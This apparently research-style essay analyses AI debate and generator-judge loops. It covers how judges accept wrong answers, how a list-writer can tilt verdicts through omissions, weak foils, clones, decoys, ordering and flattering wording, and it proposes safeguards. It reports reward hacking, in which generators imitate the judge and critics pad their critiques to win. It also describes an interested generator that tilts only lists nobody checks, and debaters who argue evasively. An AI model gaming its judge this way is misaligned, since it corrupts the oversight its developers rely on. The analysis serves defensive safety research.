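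Iyengar derived a formula for this. If a generator gives a right answer with probability *p*, each attempt ends in acceptance with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). After up to *N* independent attempts, the chance of having returned a right answer is

(*tp*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The first factor is the judge's precision, and the second is the chance that it has accepted anything. More attempts bring the second factor close to 1 but leave the first unchanged. The results below use the judge from the example and a *p* of 20%.

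| Maximum attempts | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 2 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 5 | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| 10 | 43% | 57% | under 1% |

Going from five attempts to ten raises the share of right answers by about three percentage points and the share of wrong answers by about three and a half. It also removes nearly all the cases in which the system would have reported that it had no answer. If the generator can't produce a right answer, the judge accepts a wrong one within ten attempts 97% of the time. Repeating the loop until the judge accepts an answer therefore undoes the benefit of letting it reject.

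If the generator sees why the judge rejected its earlier answers, it can fix real mistakes, but it can also find wording or errors that tend to get past this judge. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a stopping rule that limits the probability that the first accepted answer is false, however the generator reacts to feedback.

The rule needs records of past runs in which someone has checked which answers were right. In each new round, it compares the judge's recent scores with the scores of wrong answers from the same round of past runs. This gives an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the current answer is wrong. A wrong answer therefore reaches an e-value of 100 or more at most 1% of the time. In the simplest version, a loop of ten rounds that accepts an answer only at 100 or above has at most a 10% chance of accepting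 a wrong one.

This protection requires a lot of data. An e-value can't exceed the number of recorded wrong answers plus one, so reaching 100 takes at least 99 wrong answers from that round. The simple version can also be too cautious, and Hegazy and colleagues use the past runs to relax it. They tested the method on simulated data and protein design. For debate, the past runs would have to come from similar questions with the same judge and debaters, and many candidates would have to be checked by a more reliable method than the judge.

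A simpler rule is to fix a small number of attempts in advance and report that no answer was found if they all fail. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* offers a way to choose that number using a small set of questions with known answers. One of the baselines in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) instead keeps repairing a plan until more than half of the verifier's verdicts favour it or the budget runs out. If the same errors repeatedly fool the verifier, a rule like this could use most of its budget searching for a plan that contains one.

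### A new answer during the debate

Sometimes the debate uncovers the missing answer. Suppose the clock debate is between 48 and 24. To refute 48, the debater for 24 points out that the minute hand gains only 22 turns on the hour hand, one step short of the correct answer, 44. If debaters must defend fixed positions, this debater has a strong reason not to take that step, because its argument also refutes 24.

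Proposer-critic debate can waste a correct answer in the same way. The May 2026 study prompted models to try solving problems independently before relying on the proposer's answer, so a critic may already have the right solution when it objects. But the judge can only accept or reject the proposer's solution, so it can't choose a correct alternative that the critic offers.

Letting debaters enter new answers would fix this, if a new answer can win points for whoever proposes it. But a debater could abandon a refuted answer in its last speech and replace it with one that nobody has time to attack. It could also switch to a vaguer answer that is harder to refute, such as "fewer than 48". A new answer should therefore be specific, and it should get its own critique before the judge rules.

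A new answer entered during the debate should also count as another attempt. If each debater may enter two, the judge could have to rule on six candidates instead of two. With a false positive rate of 30%, the chance that it accepts at least one candidate when all are wrong rises from 51% to 88%. New answers may be better than fresh samples, because the debaters have just learned what was wrong with the old ones. But they have also survived the objections raised so far, so any remaining error could be harder for the judge to find.

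## How can whoever writes the candidate list tilt the result?

A judge can rule only on the answers it receives, even if it can reject all of them. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result without arguing for any answer.

An interested generator has a stake in which answer wins. It might be a company that would profit from one of the answers, or a model whose training rewarded it whenever judges chose the answer it preferred. A biased generator has no stake, but its training leads it to produce some answers more often or more fluently than others. Both can produce the same list, such as one for the clock question that includes 48 and 24 but not the right answer, 44.

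A biased generator is easier to catch than an interested one. Testers can measure its tilt on questions with known answers, and the tilt should be similar on similar questions. An interested generator could write fair lists whenever it recognizes a test and tilt only the lists that nobody can check. It can also tilt each list differently to suit the question.

### Leaving out the right answer

Voting theorists have studied the same kind of interference in elections. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, imagined a chairman who knows how everyone will vote and wants to make a favourite win by changing who is on the ballot.

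How easily the list's writer can tilt the result depends on the voting rule. Under Condorcet voting, the winner is the candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head. The list's writer can easily work out whom to remove to make a favourite win, because it is everyone who beats the favourite. If a judge compares every pair of clock answers and 48 loses only to 44, removing 44 makes 48 the winner. Adding candidates can't help the favourite, because anyone who beat it before still beats it.

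Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. A chairman who controls the candidate list can help a favourite by adding or deleting candidates. For example, a new candidate may draw votes away from the favourite's main rival. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that working out which candidates to add or delete is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large election.

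A small candidate set can be manipulated despite this difficulty. With ten possible answers, only 512 lists include the favourite, and a generator with its own copy of the judge could try them all. *Elections with Few Voters* also reports that controlling the candidates can be easy when there are few voters, and a debate usually has one judge.

### Choosing a weak opponent

Suppose the correct answer is 44, and the wrong answer 48 wins 30% of its debates against 44 and 80% against 24, which is also wrong. A generator that lists 24 instead of 44 as the opponent raises 48's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, without changing the judge or requiring anyone to lie. If the judge must choose one of the two answers, the chance of a correct answer falls from 70% to zero.

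The debate against 24 can mislead even a careful judge. To refute "once an hour", the debater for 48 points out that the hands form a right angle at about 12:16 and again at about 12:49. This is true and makes "twice an hour" look correct. A debater for 44 would have replied that the hands form only three right angles between two and four o'clock, at about 2:27, at 3:00 and at about 3:33.

Rankings of language models have a related problem when they compare each model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, known as the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of anchor affected the results about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. Its title recommends a middling anchor. If every answer in a debate system faced the same very weak opponent, none would have an unfair advantage, but nearly all would win and the judge would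 learn little about which was best.

### Entering the same answer twice

When Nicolaus Tideman was 12, his classmates nominated him and a girl called Michelle for class treasurer. He then nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without the extra nomination.

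*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) introduced a test for voting rules. A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outside candidate between them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether someone from the group wins, or whether a particular outsider wins. Plurality voting fails this test. A generator could therefore make a wrong answer win by entering the right answer in two wordings, which would split the judges' votes between them.

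Other rules favor candidates that have copies. The Borda rule gives a candidate a point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. Tideman points out that a candidate therefore gains on its rivals if a near-copy enters the election and every voter ranks the copy just below the original.

Counting wins across all pairs of answers can have the same effect. Suppose 44 beats the wrong answer, 48, in 60% of debates. The generator then adds a badly argued version of 48, which loses 60% of its debates with 44 and 90% of its debates with the original 48. If every pair debates once per round, 44 now averages 1.2 wins per round and the original 48 averages 1.3. The wrong answer moves into first place because it easily beats its own copy.

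Copies also distort random draws. If two rewordings of 48 get past the merging step, there are six clock answers instead of four, and the chance that a random pair includes 44 drops from 50% to 33%. The chance that the pair includes some version of 48 rises from 50% to 80%, and in a quarter of those pairs both answers are versions of 48.

When a model sees the whole list at once, adding a copy of an answer can hurt the original's chances. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. Jev had to classify short texts, such as messages from bank customers. The researchers took the right label and the strongest wrong label, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one.

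When a paraphrase of the wrong label was added, the right label's average probability fell only from 66% to 64%, because the paraphrase took most of its probability from the wrong label. If the ratio between the two original labels had stayed fixed, the right label would have fallen to about 49%. Copying a wrong answer would therefore have been a poor way to promote it.

By the same logic, a generator with a stake in the result might do better to copy the right answer, as Tideman did with his rival. Rajput and colleagues didn't test paraphrases of the right label, but they found that options merely resembling it did not measurably weaken it. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that Jev and two similar models gave different probabilities to identical copies of a correct option, depending partly on each copy's position in the list. One copy's probability could therefore greatly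 understate the answer's support.

### Adding a decoy

A decoy is an option that nobody should choose but that makes another option look better. Suppose a judge is comparing a cheap but slow travel plan with a fast but expensive one, and the generator adds a third plan that is just as slow as the cheap plan but costs slightly more. People become more likely to choose the cheap plan after seeing an option that it clearly beats, which psychologists call the attraction effect.

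*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they acted as recruiters, even when they were warned about decoys. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which decoys shifted the product choices of models that operate a graphical interface.

When Rajput and colleagues gave Jev an extra option similar to the wrong label, however, its odds moved slightly towards the right one, enough to turn an even split into about 52.5% to 47.5%. The attraction effect predicts a shift towards the wrong label. Hiring and shopping involve tradeoffs between qualities such as price and speed, whereas a classification task has one correct label. Decoys therefore seem more likely to work on questions about plans or explanations than on the clock question.

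An added option can affect the result even when it isn't a classic decoy. The experiment on Jev tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should leave the odds between the first two unchanged. The principle failed for all five kinds of added option in both main datasets, even for labels from unrelated subjects that received at most 0.1% of the probability. After allowing for random variation between calls, the typical shift was large enough to turn an even split into one between 55–45 and 63–37. The shift grew as the list got longer.

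Yet adding one option hardly changed Jev's overall accuracy, which was 85.5% before and between 85.3% and 86.1% afterwards. The shifts helped on some questions and hurt on others. This suggests that options added without an aim do little harm to overall accuracy, but a list writer with a stake in the result could keep only the additions that move the judge in the direction they want.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found reversals as well as shifts. They asked two Llama 3 models to rank three answers to a prompt, then replaced one of them with a different answer. When the replaced answer was last on the list, the order of the other two reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When it was first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%.

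The direction of the effect is hard to predict. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that in two small models, adding options helped the right answer against a given rival. In Jev, a long list of unrelated options moved the odds against the right answer. None of these experiments included a debate. Debaters might talk a judge out of such mistakes, but the debater for a favoured answer could also exploit a decoy by stressing how easily the favoured answer beats it.

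### Broad answers and confident wording

A generator can tilt the result by making its favoured answer broad and the rival answers precise. Suppose the question is why a measurement came out wrong, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance of an instrument fault and a 60% chance of a software error. If the list contains "an instrument fault" and three specific software errors, each with a 20% chance, the instrument fault is the most probable option. If it contains "a software error" and three specific instrument faults, the software error is the most probable option, even though the judge's beliefs are the same.

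A broad answer is also harder to refute than a precise one, and it may be true but much less useful. The candidates on a fair list should therefore be equally detailed, which is easy to ensure for numbers but takes judgment for explanations.

The wording can tilt the result even when the content stays the same. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers, recorded which one a model judge preferred, and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of the judges' pairwise preferences. When the judges scored each answer separately, only about 9% of the preferences implied by the scores reversed. Pairwise judges also seldom declared ties between answers of equal quality, so tone often decided which answer won.

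Model judges also tend to prefer longer answers, even when the shorter answer is clearer or more accurate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among their known biases.

These weaknesses vary between models. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose between pairs of equivalent answers, one of which included what looked like a citation. On a set of factual questions, it picked the answer with the apparent citation 85.8% of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek picked it about half the time. In another part of the study, telling GPT-5.5 to disregard citations removed its preference.

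Warnings don't always work. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between software tools with promotional descriptions and ones with neutral descriptions. The models chose the promoted tool 33 percentage points more often than chance, in subject areas that the study selected because the effect was strong there. A warning in the instructions made no detectable difference for four of the five models.

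### Clues to the right answer

The options on a list can reveal which one is right. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on new items from a two-option version of TruthfulQA. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro, it was right 41% of the time, about four times the rate expected from guessing.

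The list can contain clues to the right answer, which may be the odd one out, and options written by a model seem to make such clues stronger. A model trained to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question, was right 39% of the time on the older MMLU test, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, its advantage over guessing more than doubled. But a judge doesn't necessarily use these clues. Without the special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and Chandak and colleagues note that a model that can see the question may ignore the shortcuts.

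If the right answer in a debate experiment comes from an answer key and a model writes the wrong one, the two may differ in length or style. A judge could use that difference to reach the right verdict without following the debate. This would make the judge look better than it is, because it wouldn't have that clue in real use.

Sampling every answer from the same model removes that difference but leaves others. The most frequent answer, which is 48 in the clock example, stands out if the judge sees unmerged samples or their counts. Length can also mislead the judge, because a model may explain a familiar mistake fluently and at length but give a rare correct answer in one short line.

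A generator with a stake in the result can plant clues in the candidate list. People who write tests often make wrong options by altering the right one, so a list of 24, 48, 96 and 44 suggests that 48 is the right answer, because 24 is half of it and 96 is double. A judge that has learned this pattern from tests could lean towards 48 before the debate starts.

### Setting the order

The order of the answers matters even within a single comparison. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half of its verdicts, so these judges were often responding to position.

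The effect of option order isn't universal. Jev showed almost no preference for the first option across all its items. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that some models chose products almost entirely by position, though they favoured different positions. For the people in the study, order made a difference of only 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

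Position matters more in long lists. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, increased the number of options from 5 to 160, with exactly one correct. Accuracy fell across tasks and models, and the models increasingly chose options near the start. Adding a similar amount of irrelevant text did not have the same effect. Asking models to reason step by step raised their accuracy but didn't stop the decline. A generator could therefore favour one answer by padding the list and placing that answer near the top.

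The generator can also tilt the result through the order of the debates. Suppose three answers form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of debates. A and B debate first, and the winner faces C. C has a 60% chance of facing A, which it beats 60% of the time, and a 40% chance of facing B, which it beats 40% of the time. C therefore wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while A and B each win 24% of the time. Whoever sets the order can give any of the three answers this advantage by having it enter last.

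Most of C's advantage comes from skipping a round, since C would win 50% of the time even if every debate were a coin toss. The cycle matters more when verdicts are more predictable. If each answer beats the next 90% of the time, the answer that skips a round wins 82% of the time.

Bartholdi and colleagues describe a quick way to find a sequence of debates that the chairman's favourite wins, when the verdicts are certain. The favourite doesn't need to beat every other candidate, as long as a chain of wins leads from it to each of them. For example, if the favourite beats A and A beats B, but B beats the favourite, the chairman has A eliminate B before the favourite debates A.

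Model judges sometimes produce such cycles. In a separate test, Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent rankings of three answers in 10.8% of cases for the smaller Llama 3 model and 7.6% for the larger one. *ELSPR* (2025) cites evidence that even GPT-4 ranked answers inconsistently, and that six prompts did little to fix this.

The order of the candidate list can affect the result even when the win rates don't form a cycle. Suppose the answer 44 wins 70% of its debates against 48 and 80% against 24, while 48 wins 80% of its debates against 24. The right answer, 44, is the strongest candidate, but its chance of winning still depends on whether it skips the first round.

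| Answer that skips the first round | 44 wins | 48 wins | 24 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 48 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| 24 | 56% | 24% | 20% |

A generator that favours 48 can raise that answer's chance of winning from 24% to 40% this way, even though every answer stays on the list and competes.

### One judge instead of many voters

A losing candidate may still change who wins an election by running. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, considered voting procedures that elect any candidate whom every voter ranks first. They showed that with three or more candidates, such a procedure can ensure that a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner only if one voter can dictate the result.

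The 1998 draft of *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* gives an example in which three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If they vote sincerely, A beats B by two votes to one and then loses to C. If A withdraws, B beats C. So A loses either way but can decide whether B or C wins.

A debate with one judge, who is the dictator in the theorem, would avoid this problem if the judge had a fixed ranking of the answers and always chose the highest one on the list. Removing a losing answer would then never change the result. But the experiments on added options show that models don't reliably have a fixed ranking. A panel that decides by majority would face the problem even if each judge had such a ranking.

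The judge also learns about the answers from the debate, whereas the voters in these theories have already made up their minds. Changing an answer's opponent therefore changes what the judge knows, as when debating against 24 makes 48 look correct. An election can be fair without any candidate being the right one, but a debate system that faithfully follows its judge's preferences fails if the judge prefers a wrong answer.

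### Safeguards

Taking candidates from several independent generators is the most direct protection against omission. If each of three generators leaves out the right answer 40% of the time, and their omissions are independent, all three leave it out 6.4% of the time. Shared misconceptions would raise this figure. A generator with a stake in the result cannot keep out an answer that another supplies, but it can still add copies and decoys.

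The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the generators. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points after allowing for answer quality. If only one generator belongs to the judge's family, its candidates may have an unfair advantage.

Another safeguard is to let the opponent of a favoured answer add an answer of its own before the debates begin. In the weak-foil example, restoring 44 as the opponent would cancel the 50-point gain. This only works if the opponent knows the right answer and benefits from entering it. (Debaters who write all the answers themselves raise further problems.)

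Results on Condorcet voting support letting people add answers but not delete them. If the system compares every pair and requires the winner to beat all the others, adding answers can't make a losing answer win, but deleting the answers that beat it can. This guarantee assumes that the judge's verdicts are fixed. If an answer instead has an independent 90% chance of winning each debate, it beats all of its rivals 73% of the time when there are three, but only 35% of the time when there are ten. The system should therefore limit how many answers anyone may add.

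Random pairing stops the generator from choosing which answers face each other, but it doesn't help much if the list contains mostly weak answers. Suppose the system draws 48's opponent at random from 44 and two weak answers that 48 beats 80% of the time. On average, 48 wins 63% of its debates. If the generator adds seven more answers that weak, this rises to 75%. Random pairing therefore works best with independent generators and a limit on list length.

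Comparing every pair removes the generator's control over the foils and the sequence, but if the answer with the most wins is chosen, adding copies can still tilt the result. Tideman's ranked pairs rule largely avoids this problem. It accepts pairwise results in order from the biggest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. In the example with the badly argued copy of 48, it accepts that 48 beats its copy and then that 44 beats both, so 44 wins. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, added a tie-breaking rule that makes the method fully independent of clones.

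To measure the margins, the system has to run several debates for each pair or ask several judges. With ten candidates and five debates per pair, that means 225 debates.

Position effects are easier to deal with. The system can show each pair in both orders and treat the result as a tie if the verdict reverses. For longer lists, Lin and colleagues tried combining choices made from several shuffles of the list, and splitting the options into small groups before a final comparison. With 160 options, each method raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points on two tasks.

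Separate verdicts on each answer prevent most list effects, but they may make it harder to identify the best answer. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option, adding other options barely affected the results. However, picking the option with the most confident "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev choose from the full list. With 128 options, the yes-or-no method was right 69% of the time, compared with 85% for choosing from the full list. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, separate scores were also less sensitive to tone, so they make more sense when manipulation is a greater worry than an honest judge's mistakes.

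A developer can also check a verdict by changing the list and asking the judge again. If removing a losing answer or replacing the foil changes the winner, the system should treat the question as unresolved or hold more debates. This check requires extra judging, and it can't detect when the right answer is missing from every version of the list.

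## Does letting the debaters name their own answers fix the list?

A generator can leave out 44 or pair 48 with a weak alternative only because the debaters don't write the list themselves. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 protocol, each agent states its own answer before the arguments begin, so no agent has to defend an answer that someone else picked.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Bob can beat a mediocre answer by naming a better one, so Alice is safe only if she opens with the best. If she switches to Hawaii halfway through, she still loses, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

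Holding debaters to their opening answer matters a good deal. In the 2018 test with handwritten digits, the judge saw only six pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the lying program had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't. (The experimenters still chose which program would lie, so this tests the commitment and not the free choice of an answer.)

### Why a debater would name the right answer

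Suppose two equally skilled debaters name their answers at the same time, and each wants only to win. Let *w*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the judge picks answer *a* over answer *b* after a debate. One debater always wins, so *w*(*b*, *a*) = 1 − *w*(*a*, *b*), and two debaters with the same answer each win half the time. Let *t* be the right answer, and assume the judge favours it over every other answer *b*, so *w*(*t*, *b*) > 1/2.

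If the opponent names *t*, a debater that also names *t* wins half the time. A debater that names *b* wins with probability 1 − *w*(*t*, *b*), which is less than half. When both name *t*, neither can gain by switching to *b* on its own, so both naming *t* is a Nash equilibrium.

There is no other equilibrium. Each debater can win at least half the time by naming *t*, and their chances of winning add up to one, so each wins exactly half the time in any equilibrium. But if a debater sometimes named another answer, its opponent could win more than half the time by naming *t*.

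For the clock question, suppose again that 44 beats 48 in 70% of debates and that each beats 24 in 80%. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

| Debater names | Opponent names 44 | Opponent names 48 | Opponent names 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 48 | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| 24 | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Naming 44 is at least as good as the alternatives in every column, but the best answer to name can depend on what the opponent names. If 48 beat 24 in 95% of debates, a debater would do better naming 48 against an opponent that named 24. However, an opponent playing to win has no reason to name 24.

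Letting debaters name their own answers removes several ways to bias the list. No debater wants to defend a weak answer that makes the other side look better, and a debater who can name only one answer can't add copies or decoys. At equilibrium, the debaters all name the same answer, so they have nothing to disagree about.

Competition has less influence on a debater with a stake in one answer. Suppose a debater earns one point for winning and *s* extra points whenever 48 becomes the final answer, whoever defended it. Against an opponent that names 44, it expects 0.5 points from naming 44 and 0.3(1 + *s*) from naming 48, so it names 44 unless *s* is above two thirds. But if its opponent has the same stake, it is also an equilibrium for both to name 48 once *s* exceeds about 0.29, because a debater that switched to 44 would win more often but lose the bonus 70% of the time. Competition therefore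 works less well against an interest that both debaters share, and two copies of one model probably share most of their interests.

### An answer that neither debater can find

The argument holds only if the debaters can produce *t*. If neither can find 44, then by the same reasoning the equilibrium is 48, which beats every other answer they can name.

Before any training, letting the debaters name their answers can lower coverage. The model in the clock example answers 44 in 10% of its samples. If two copies each name the first answer they sample, at least one names 44 only 19% of the time, whereas a list of ten samples would include it 65% of the time. A debater can make up for this by sampling ten answers in private and naming the one it expects to win, but it then has to recognize that 44 is the strongest even though about half its samples are 48.

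Debaters that can't find the answer should be able to say so. Irving and colleagues proposed that the judge reward an agent for admitting ignorance if it can also show that the ignorance is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find a decisive advantage of Bali. If this argument wins too easily, every debate will end with it. Developers would notice agents that always plead ignorance, but they might not notice agents that answer confidently when they should have pleaded ignorance.

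### When a false answer is easier to defend

If one number in the table changes so that 48 beats 44 in 60% of debates, then 48 beats every rival, and both debaters name it even if both know that it is wrong. A list from an outside generator with both answers on it would have given 44 a 40% chance of winning, but 44 has no chance when the debaters name their own answers.

In the short theoretical preprint *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) reaches a similar result in a model with several agents who all know the truth. The agents name their answers in turn, and the person has to choose one of those answers. Each agent then presents evidence for its answer over several rounds. Each piece of evidence raises the person's score for the answer it supports, by 1 if that answer is false and by 1 + λ if it is true, so λ is positive if the truth is easier to argue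 for and negative if it is harder. The person takes the evidence at face value and ignores that the agents selected it.

Suppose there are two agents, two possible answers and enough rounds to overcome the person's initial opinion. Both agents then name the truth if λ is positive and the falsehood if λ is negative, even if they would slightly prefer the person to believe the other answer. Since they agree, no debate takes place and the person has to accept their answer.

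With a third agent added, two agents can argue the same side and present twice as much evidence as the one opposing them, so a small difference in how easily the answers can be argued no longer matters. The agents all join the side they slightly prefer, whether it is true or false. This assumes that two agents making the same case are twice as persuasive as one, which might not be true for a careful judge.

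Nobody knows whether the truth is generally easier to argue for. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may need to rebut it with premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. This is a risk with the clock question, because "twice an hour" sounds right to most people before they hear any argument.

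In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019, people defending wrong answers avoided precise replies, pretended not to understand questions, and steered the exchange away from the weak parts of their case. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true but led to a false conclusion. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable.

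Barnes and colleagues then tightened the rules so that a debater could question several copies of its opponent, which weren't allowed to communicate, and quote any contradictions to the judge. This seemed to help, but it left a problem that the group was still working on. A debater could present an argument so large that its opponent couldn't locate the mistake in it, even while knowing there was one. An argument counted as correct unless someone identified a flaw in it, so the debater defending 44 could lose to such an argument for 48 even though both debaters knew it was flawed.

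There may also be no answer that the judge favours over all its rivals. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of debates. If a debater always names the same answer, its opponent will name the one that beats it, so the only equilibrium is for each debater to choose among the three at random with equal probability. If A is right, at least one debater names it 56% of the time, but it becomes the final answer only a third of the time, as often as if the final answer were picked at random from the three.

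### Two copies of one model

Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. The easiest way to do this is self-play, in which one model plays both sides. They also suggested letting each side read the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

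Neither measure helps when both sides make the same honest mistake. Suppose a model knows the right answer to 60% of questions and is reliably wrong on the rest. Two copies of it will still name the right answer to only 60% of questions. If the opponent is instead a different model that is also right on 60% of questions, including half of those the first model gets wrong, the pair will name the right answer to 80%.

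A shared mistake is also hard for the judge to detect, because it sees two debaters agreeing whether both name 48 or both name 44. If both name 48, they may have overlooked 44, or they may have considered it and expected it to lose. Before training, two copies of the clock model would name the same answer 36% of the time, and about seven in ten of those shared answers would be 48. A system that treats agreement as a sign of truth would accept 48 in those cases without any objection being raised.

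When the copies do disagree, the one with the right answer may still argue for it poorly. Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe, so a model that usually answers 48 will probably defend 48 better than 44. That would lower 44's chance of winning, and the equilibrium argument depends on that chance.

Using different models lessens this problem, but they may be unequal in skill. If the weaker one names 44 and the stronger one names 48, the stronger one may win because it debates better, not because 48 is correct. Repeating the debate with the sides swapped would show how much of the result came from skill, but it would force each model to defend an answer it didn't choose.

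### What training does to the answers

An equilibrium describes where training might end up. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which discusses debate as one of several ways to supervise advanced systems, notes that training has to converge to an equilibrium in which both copies try to help the user. An untrained model isn't at any equilibrium, so it names whatever answer it tends to give, whether or not that answer would win.

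Training changes this by making winning answers more likely. As a simple example, suppose the clock model debates copies of itself, and each update multiplies an answer's probability by that answer's win rate divided by the average win rate of 50%. The win rates are the original ones, in which the judge prefers 44 to 48 and 22 is as weak as 24.

| Updates | Names 44 | Names 48 | Names 24 or 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
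| 0 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 26% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| 6 | 55% | 45% | under 1% |

At first the popular mistake also becomes more common, because it often faces even weaker answers. It starts to decline only once those answers have nearly disappeared and it often faces 44. Someone who stopped after three updates would conclude that training had strengthened the mistake.

If 44 starts at zero, it stays at zero, since an update can only multiply what is already there. A rare answer has nearly the same problem in practice. If the model gives 44 once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight answers to the question, all eight will miss it 99.2% of the time, and no reward for 44 will reach the model. (Practice on other questions might still make it more likely, for instance by teaching the model to count relative turns.)

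### A trained critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether debate training improves the answers a model proposes. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both proposer and critic. As proposer, it solved competition-style mathematics problems, and as critic, it argued against the solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training.

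The judge voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In this setup, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results. For comparison, they also trained the generator without a critic, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and, separately, with rewards taken directly from the answer key.

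The equilibrium condition is slightly different here because only the generator names an answer. The generator does best by naming the answer that most often survives criticism, so it will learn to name the right answer if that answer survives more often than any wrong one it can find, even though the judge never compares them.

On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with training on the true labels. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's rewards without a critic and training on the true labels. The judge was right 66.7% of the time when it solved the problems by itself, and the generator started slightly below that.

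The two-point advantage is small, and the evidence for it is somewhat weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They had three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with true labels.

Without the critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the generator's reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in its reward. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the generator's solutions contained comments that imitated the judge. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Real open-ended questions have no answer key to show when to stop training, so sustained accuracy matters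 more than the two-point difference.

### Keeping the critic in check

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer critiques. The main runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. They also concede that a 150-word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

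Instructions didn't keep the critic honest. When prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training. Later it rarely conceded and quibbled over the wording of problems, as it also did when prompted to argue against the solution.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whichever side that favoured, and it improved only slowly. It could learn to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for that alone, so the difficulty was persuading the judge. This matters for the equilibrium argument because a debater that knows the truth but can't convince the judge of it has little reason to name it.

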